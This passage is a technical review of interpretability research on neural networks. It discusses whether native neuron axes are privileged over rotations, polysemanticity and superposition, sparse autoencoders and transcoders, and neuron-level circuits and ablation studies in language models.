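In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective, which was either to match the axes of a reference network at a chosen layer or to avoid them. At every layer tested, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

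Soft matching responds to geometry as well as tuning, which weakens this evidence about axes. A network penalised for resembling the reference might move away from a useful geometry, not just from useful axes. A comparison with networks trained to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two effects, because the copy has the same geometry but different units. If those networks still classified less accurately, the axes would be the likely cause.

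### The residual streams of 12 language models

The residual stream is a harder case, because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time. De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three were versions of Mamba, which isn't a transformer but also has a residual stream. They averaged each coordinate's activity over the words of a sentence and matched each unit to its best partner rather than using soft matching. The bias towards wide networks can't explain their main result, since rotating a layer doesn't change its width.

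Using 627 sentences, they first compared Pythia-160M, a small language model with public training checkpoints, with the 11 other models and with a copy of itself trained from a different random start. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs, by 0.021 on average. The two versions of Pythia-160M had a correlation of 0.30 in the native axes, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. Every pair included Pythia-160M, so the 12 results are not fully independent, and comparing the other models with each other would be a useful check.

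The second target was the human brain. Volunteers in two experiments had read the same sentences in a scanner, and the researchers selected voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, from the areas that respond to language. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

These correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. A selected voxel's responses to the same sentences correlated across sessions at an average of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. Responses were typically averaged over three sessions, and at that level of noise even a perfect model of the voxels would reach correlations of only about 0.48 and 0.56. The models' units are far below that. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the result connects single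 model coordinates with patches of cortex, not with single neurons.

The third set of targets consisted of five linguistic features. For three, the models read pairs of items, only one of which was well formed or true. The other two used human ratings of 13,372 words.

| Feature | Native minus rotated | Models where native was better | Score of best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
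| Grammar (12 kinds of error) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of sight, sound and other senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings of emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes fell well short of the best rotation for every feature in every model. The researchers fitted the best rotation separately to each feature, but its advantage did not depend on this. They also searched for a single rotation to serve all the features at once, and it did almost as well.

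That comparison is a demanding test of the native axes. There are 23 target variables, and even the smallest model has 768 coordinates, so a rotation can align a separate axis with each of 23 roughly perpendicular directions and leave hundreds unused. The high scores therefore mainly confirm that a linear readout can recover the features. No network could have a separate unit for every feature that researchers might later test. The native axes' lower scores do show, however, that a search for single coordinates devoted to these features would miss most of the available information.

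The gap is smaller for the brain. With all the voxels in the language areas included, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for the native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from the random rotations to the best one.

### Sparser readouts and the effect of training

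De Varda and colleagues also asked how many coordinates a readout needs. They trained linear readouts to predict the linguistic features and measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. On the scale they used, kurtosis is about 0 for weights drawn from a normal distribution and 95 for a readout of 100 units that puts all its weight on one of them. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis in the native axes than after random rotation.

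De Varda and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a sparse readout might prevent one computation from disturbing another, because changing a few units for one feature would leave the units for other features unchanged. They also fitted the readouts themselves, and the model's later layers may combine the coordinates differently. The result therefore shows that a few coordinates carry unusually useful signals, but not that the model uses them.

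To find out when the preference for native axes arises, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training. The models in each pair were the same size but started from different random weights and were trained on text in a different order. Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end, the average was 0.014, and the advantage had grown at all five model sizes. Most of the growth came after the models had been trained on about 60 billion words and word fragments.

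In the four larger model sizes, the overall match between units peaked early, fell, and then partly recovered, while the advantage of the native axes slowly increased. In the two largest, the similarity of the models' geometries also kept rising. So models' geometries can become more similar while their individual units match less well, and researchers who measured only geometry or only unit matching would misjudge how alike the models were becoming.

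### Features that recur only after a rotation

Six months before de Varda and colleagues' study, McCann (May 2026) argued in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation. McCann compared nine versions of Pythia-70m that were trained from different random starts, each with 512 coordinates in its stream. He first trained a sparse autoencoder on one version. This second network learns a long list of feature directions and rebuilds each pattern of activity from a few of them.

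When McCann applied the autoencoder to another version's activity, its reconstruction was worse in most layers than predicting the average activity. After he applied the rotation that best aligned the two versions' activity, the autoencoder accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotation would have been unnecessary if each coordinate had the same meaning in every version.

McCann offers two measurements as evidence that the rotations are random, but neither rules out recurring units. The first is a rotation's distance from the identity matrix, which leaves every coordinate where it is. The average distance was 31.99, close to the roughly 32.00 expected of a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But if every unit recurred perfectly in a random order, the distance would typically be 31.97. The second measurement is the distribution of the rotation's eigenvalues, numbers that describe the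 angles through which it turns different planes. These are spread almost evenly for both a random rotation and a large random reordering, so it would be hard to tell the two apart with this test as well.

In a third, more informative measurement, McCann searched for the reordering of units closest to each rotation. The distance between the two was 29.6, whereas it would be 0 if the rotation had only reordered the units. This corresponds to an average weight of 0.14 between a coordinate and its partner, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCann attributes even this small weight to the search, which would produce some chance resemblance with any random matrix.

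Most residual-stream coordinates therefore do not recur from one training run to the next. De Varda and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Pythia-70m was one of the five sizes in their training analysis, where the final advantage of the native axes ranged from about 0.009 to 0.017. An almost arbitrary rotation with a slight preference for the native axes would produce both sets of results. McCann's description of the rotations as uniformly random is probably a little too strong, but it's a better first approximation than assuming that coordinates keep their meanings.

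McCann's evidence that the same features recur after rotation is also incomplete. In a smaller transformer trained on nested brackets, he found that the autoencoder could reconstruct random noise almost as well as real activity if the noise had the same average and covariance. Good reconstruction after rotation may therefore show only that the networks' activity varies by similar amounts in corresponding directions. A stricter test is whether each feature becomes active on the same text in both models. For Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which means much of the features' activity still differs.

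One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotation. He trained separate autoencoders on different versions and compared the directions they used to rebuild activity, without rotating anything. In the middle layers, the average cosine between best-matching directions was 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means identical. If the two streams differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions would typically be about 0.16. McCann concludes that such matches are a misleading sign of shared features. The matches might instead result from how he trained the autoencoders, for example from identical starting values. Repeating the comparison with independent starting values would test this.

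The axes also change within a single training run. When McCann applied an autoencoder from one stage of Pythia-70m's training to the same layer at a much later stage, it again did worse than predicting the average, and a rotation raised the explained variance to 73%. The comparison covers only one layer of one model, but a description of what a residual-stream coordinate responds to early in training may not apply at the end.

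### Whether so small a difference justifies studying single units

The native axes' advantage over rotated ones in all 12 pairs is good evidence that the native axes of language models are not wholly arbitrary, and that methods which ignore rotation miss some shared structure. But the advantage is small. At a correlation of 0.27, a unit accounts for only about 7% of the variance in its partner, compared with about 6% for a randomly rotated axis. Someone who knows what a typical coordinate responds to in one model can therefore predict very little about any coordinate in another.

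De Varda and colleagues' averages could hide large differences between coordinates, however. The average difference would be 0.02 if 4% of coordinates had a correlation 0.5 higher than their best rotated match and the rest had no advantage, but also if every coordinate had an advantage of 0.02. In the first case, a researcher could identify the recurring coordinates and study them individually, whereas no coordinate would be worth singling out in the second.

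Earlier evidence of the first pattern in MLP neurons comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Wes Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text to compare neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. For each neuron, they scored the best match in every other model and subtracted the score of the best match available after a random rotation. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5. Between 1% and 5% of neurons qualified, depending on the model, and many had a recognisable role, such as responding to a particular word or to a position in the text.

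De Varda and colleagues suggest that these two results might be connected. If a few MLP neurons supply most of a residual-stream coordinate's input, the coordinate may inherit their tuning, so recurring neurons could produce recurring coordinates. To test this, researchers could find the coordinates with the largest advantage over rotation and check whether universal neurons feed them.

Until someone does, the evidence needed to justify analysing single units depends on the network. Starting with single units is reasonable in sensory cortex and image classifiers, where the native axes come close to the best rotation. For a coordinate of a language model's residual stream, a researcher should first compare it with rotated coordinates. If it appears to track negation, for example, its correlation with negation on new sentences should exceed that of the best rotated coordinate in nearly all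 of, say, 1,000 random rotations of the layer. Many coordinates will probably fail this test, and for those a direction that combines several units is likely to be the better description.

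## Whether single neurons in language models can be read and matter to behaviour

To explain why a particular language model produced the wrong verb, we need to know what that model's neurons do, whether or not another optimal network would contain the same neurons. This is an objection to the claim that single neurons are worth analysing only when their tunings are unique, and it would still apply if the scattering condition were necessary for uniqueness.

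### Describing one network

One reply is that a description of one network may not apply to any other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes idiographic research, which describes a single case, from nomothetic research, which seeks general claims. A list of the components that do a job can be enough for idiographic research. Trott thinks most research on the inner workings of language models seeks general claims, for which such a list is little help because a component's position within its layer is arbitrary.

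Trott tested which findings generalise between networks by studying attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps in every size of model, but their positions varied much more than their timing. A claim about when such heads form would therefore probably hold for a new run, but a particular head's layer and number might differ.

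Descriptions of neurons can also go out of date within a single training run. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as the *for* loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. At each checkpoint, Wilam identified the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most to each element. For 16 elements, the grammar constrains certain later tokens, so Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted them. The error on those tokens stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the sets of neurons kept changing until the end.

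By then, only 14% of the neurons in the sets measured at the 4% point were still in those sets. Removing a current set raised the error by 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size, equivalent to cutting the probability of the right token by a third. Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing an old set from that of removing a random one.

These results limit how widely a description applies, but they don't refute the objection. A company that deploys a fixed model can usefully study that model's neurons, as long as it repeats the work after further training. Only someone studying how language models in general handle *for* loops needs evidence that the neurons recur across models.

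However, rotated axes also describe a given network exactly, provided that the weights applied to them are rotated to match. An interest in only one network therefore does not justify describing it neuron by neuron. Justifying that choice requires separate evidence that neurons are easier to understand than other directions, or that fewer neurons than other directions are needed to account for a behaviour.

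### Several features in one unit

The main reason to doubt that neurons are easy to understand is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match clean features. They explained this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

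Suppose two units must track whether a text is in French, contains computer code or gives a recipe. If their responses are u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, later units can detect the three features with ReLU(u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>), ReLU(u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) and ReLU(u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> − 1).

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French detector | Code detector | Recipe detector |
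|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detectors work whenever only one feature is present, but they misclassify French text with code as a recipe. Superposition therefore suits features that are usually absent, because they rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1% of texts, the response (1, 1) means a recipe about 99% of the time, but if each is present in half of all texts, the response is equally likely to mean French with code.

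Unit 1 responds to French and recipes, and unit 2 to code and recipes, so both are polysemantic. Yet their responses are the same as in the tone-and-flash code, where swapping the units is the only rotation that keeps all the activity non-negative. If this code is optimal for an objective that depends only on Q, every optimal pair of units has these two tuning curves. Unique tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit has a simple description.

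Superposition is only one cause of polysemantic units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three others, including features that are perpendicular but not aligned with the units. For example, in a layer with two units, French might produce the activations (0.71, 0.71) and code (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both features, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. A rotation would give each feature its own unit, but no rotation could do this in superposition, such as when two units represent three features.

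Polysemantic neurons appear to be common. According to the same post, GPT-4's short descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. A better method might describe more of them this well. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both single-feature neurons and superposition in real language models.

The proportions also change with a model's size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons in independently trained language models of up to 30 billion parameters and counted the pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. The count grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many such pairs, so the share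 of neurons in them falls by about 60%.

The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features have their own neurons, while other features share neurons in ways that differ between networks. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that many of GPT-2's universal neurons have recognisable roles. A researcher who studied only the matched neurons would ignore most of the network, and a larger share of it as models grew.

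### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Because of superposition, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, like those McCann trained on residual streams, to find the feature directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied this method to language models. A sparse autoencoder computes feature activations, such as f = ReLU(Wx + b), from a pattern of activity x, then rebuilds x by summing the feature directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt pattern while keeping most features at zero, either by penalising activity or by allowing only a fixed number to be active.

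In the two-unit example, a sparse autoencoder could learn three directions of length 1, one for each feature. It could then rebuild the pattern (1, 1) by setting the French and code features to 1 each, or by setting the recipe feature alone to 1.41. A penalty on total activity favours the recipe feature, because 1.41 is less than 2, even for French text with code, which produces the same pattern as a recipe.

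A transcoder has a similar structure but learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Researchers can replace the block with a transcoder and trace how one feature affects another.

Neither method reproduces the original activity perfectly, and what it leaves out may affect the model's behaviour. Both can also split one feature into several, and researchers have to train them separately for each model. These drawbacks are a reason to check whether analysing the original neurons is enough.

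### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made this comparison for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. The sentences followed four templates and came in pairs that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". After "The parents", they measured the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". They used 300 pairs to rank units by estimated influence on this difference, then tested circuits of the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

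To remove a unit, they fixed its activity at its average. Let m be the average score difference. They judged each circuit by two measures:

Faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with all units removed) / (m for the whole model − m with all units removed)

Completeness = (m with only the circuit removed − m with all units removed) / (m for the whole model − m with all units removed)

For example, suppose the difference is 5 in the whole model and 1 with all the units removed. If it is 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If it is 1.2 with only the circuit removed, completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is needed because a faithful circuit might have a backup elsewhere in the network. Removing such a circuit would do little damage, so its completeness would be close to 1.

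Both measures were almost perfect with about 200 MLP neurons. The model has about 459,000. The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, which the model adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special. But their comparison doesn't test rotation alone, because the output weights also compress the activity into fewer dimensions. Comparing the neurons with rotated versions of themselves would separate the effect of rotation from that of compression.

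How neurons were ranked also affected the size of the circuits. Earlier studies commonly used integrated gradients, which estimate a unit's influence by averaging over several steps between two inputs. The circuits became smaller when Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching, which replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations to estimate each unit's influence. They still tested the circuits on the original model. Earlier researchers may therefore have found neurons unsuitable for tracing circuits partly because of how they selected the neurons.

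In a second study, Arora and colleagues asked a chat-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to get from the city to Texas, then to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

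One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. In most cases, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state by scaling the neuron's activity between zero and twice its normal level. This is strong evidence that some single neurons have both a readable role and a causal one. It is weaker evidence about the other 234 influential neurons in the Dallas circuit, which the researchers did not select. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

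Llama's MLP neurons are gated and can have negative activity, so they don't satisfy the first premise of the theorem on unique tunings. They still help explain what this model does, which supports the objection that single-neuron analysis doesn't require unique tunings.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons can play the same role as learned features, the two may often be the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by comparing the directions that each feature and each neuron reads from and writes to.

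A gated neuron multiplies two quantities, so the direction it reads is less obvious. When its gate g is large and positive, its activity is close to gu, where u is the second weighted sum. The activity is then strongly positive if u is also large and positive, and strongly negative if u is far below zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two features, a positive one that reads along the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors and a negative one that reads along their difference.

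They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely matched those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, neuron features typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 models, this share rose from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion. In early layers, the share was close to zero.

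Neuron features were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features each from different random starts, 9,800 features recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With about a million features each, 22,000 recurred, but only 10,500 of these were neuron features. Making the transcoders 30 times wider therefore little more than doubled the number of recurring features. Many of the recurring features in the wider transcoders did not copy a neuron, so transcoders reliably learn more than copies of neurons.

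Another test measured how small changes in a block's input changed its output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's response to these changes matched the real block's with a score of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The features that copied neurons scored equally well on their own, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. The transcoder captured rather little of this local behaviour overall, and most of what it did capture came from the features that copied neurons.

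Neurons did less well as detectors of single concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski automatically tested how easily texts that activate one unit can be told apart from texts that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the full range of activity. A description based on a neuron's top examples may therefore be right about those examples and wrong about most of the others, as with the image-classifier axes that looked like dog detectors.

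Neurons also missed fine-grained features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the neuron or transcoder feature that best predicted each phrase, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features but for almost none of the neurons. Yet the neurons averaged 0.988 on the usual measure of prediction, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

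The high score is possible because common tests only require a neuron to respond more strongly to the phrase than to most other texts. Suppose a neuron's response is 3 for texts with the phrase, 0 for 98% of other texts and 10 for the remaining 2%. It would score 0.98, even though its strongest responses are to texts without the phrase. A good score therefore doesn't show that a neuron responds only to one feature.

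Some concepts require several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, none of them dedicated to the colour. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded to red more specifically, so in this case they were easier to read than the individual neurons.

### Groups of neurons that recur

Arora and colleagues chose in advance which behaviours to study. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first looked for groups of neurons and then worked out their functions. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B had the most influence on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network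 into communities of up to 128 neurons.

They then tested the communities on new prompts. A community had to be necessary, meaning that silencing it greatly changed the model's predictions. It also had to be sufficient within a set of layers, meaning that the predictions barely changed when they silenced the other MLP neurons there. They left a few of those other neurons active because they were among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts. Silencing the whole set of layers also had to change the predictions. Otherwise, a community could count as sufficient merely because those layers didn't matter.

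One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured changes in the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. Silencing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when the researchers kept these six and four of the neurons that are influential for many prompts, but silenced about 86,000 others in the same layers. Of the prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

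Communities passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of prompts. With thousands of communities and many sets of layers, some would pass by luck, and random groups passed for 3% of prompts. A community that passes in one layer explains only that layer's contribution, and the share fell to 3.3% when a single community had to explain at least 12 layers. The true figure could be higher, because the search covered only the last token of each prompt and may have missed some communities. The communities found so far account for a small part of what the model does, and common phrases are the largest class.

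The evidence is also mixed on whether a model uses the same neurons each time it does a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest estimated influence. They defined a task's shared circuit as the neurons selected for at least half of its examples. The median fraction of selected neurons that belonged to this circuit was only about 4%. When they repeated the analysis with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median was 78% or 89%, depending on how they estimated influence.

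However, the shared neurons were much more specific to their task than the larger components were. Silencing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than silencing another task's circuit. For the larger components, the difference was at most about 5 points. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, with high specificity and low consistency.

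Two facts help reconcile Li and Subramani's result with Arora and colleagues' small circuit. The top 10% of neurons in these models is 23,000 to 35,000 neurons for each example, so the 4% that recur still number roughly 900 to 1,400. Verb agreement in four sentence templates is also a much more uniform task than answering science questions. But neurons recurred far less than larger components at every circuit size tested, even when only the top 1% were selected. A circuit found on a few examples may therefore describe those examples better than it describes the task.

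Which neurons are identified also depends on the method. Li and Subramani used two methods to find the neurons in a task's circuit, and only about 16% of the neurons selected by at least one method were selected by both. Researchers can reduce this dependence by silencing the selected neurons and checking the effect on new examples.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

A neuron can be easy to describe without mattering much to behaviour. The best-known early evidence comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who studied image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity as

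(μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>),

where μ<sub>max</sub> is its average response to the class of images that drives it most and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

They then silenced units and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity and importance had a correlation of only 0.095. In a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, the correlation was −0.43, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

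But average error can hide an important effect on one class. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and losing one unit reduces its accuracy on dogs from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some units matter mainly for particular classes. Randomly rotated directions were less specialised, which is evidence that the native axes were special in those networks, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

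*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that silencing units in a trained network also can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place, and that other units may compensate for the lost one. To get around both problems, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need class selectivity to perform well, and that in some cases it impaired them. Class selectivity is only one kind of tuning, so this doesn't show that networks can do without selectivity for edges or grammar.

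In language models, compensation can almost completely hide a neuron's role. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six neurons that promote vowels after "an", while silencing most other MLP neurons in the same layers.

| Neurons kept | Average change in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron restores most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it from the full group of six changes almost nothing. A researcher who only silenced neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Redundancy varies between groups. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the figure from 0.05 to 7.37.

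Most single neurons have effects too small to measure reliably. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, silenced neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it worked through maths problems. The median effect on the model's error was 0.000024 nats, about a quarter of what rounding alone could produce. When Mishra ranked single neurons by importance using two separate halves of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

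The effects of removing neurons one at a time didn't add up to the effect of removing them as a group. Mishra tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. For every group, the individual effects summed to a reduction in error, but removing the whole group raised the error in 90% of cases. Mishra attributes this to effects that cancel out. Rounding may also contribute, since the individual effects were below the level of rounding.

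A median is a poor guide to exceptional neurons, such as the one for copying names. In an even more extreme case, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing three neurons in Qwen models raised perplexity from below 10 to tens of thousands. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The same three neurons were critical whatever the input, so their importance doesn't reveal how the model does any particular task.

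Selectivity is a better guide to what neurons do when researchers silence them in groups and look for specific effects. In six language models, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the neurons with the most influence on each of 46 tasks. Silencing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, but affected tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but kept most of their reasoning ability.

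Silencing selective neurons may have less of an extra effect, compared with silencing other neurons, in larger models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared groups of neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as "match", with equally large groups that don't. Silencing the selective groups had three to five times the effect of silencing the others in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times the effect in models of 12 to 13 billion. All the effects were small.

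*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that silencing a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words had a negligible effect, because other units carried the same feature. The paper therefore recommends removing the feature's direction from the whole layer instead of silencing one unit. This tests whether the network uses the feature, but not whether a particular neuron matters.

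Sparse-autoencoder features can also be selective without being essential. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in a task where the model has to choose between two people. Removing a feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 when the right name was the one the feature responds to, and had almost no effect otherwise. But the average lead was 3.71, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time after the researchers removed the five most selective features together.
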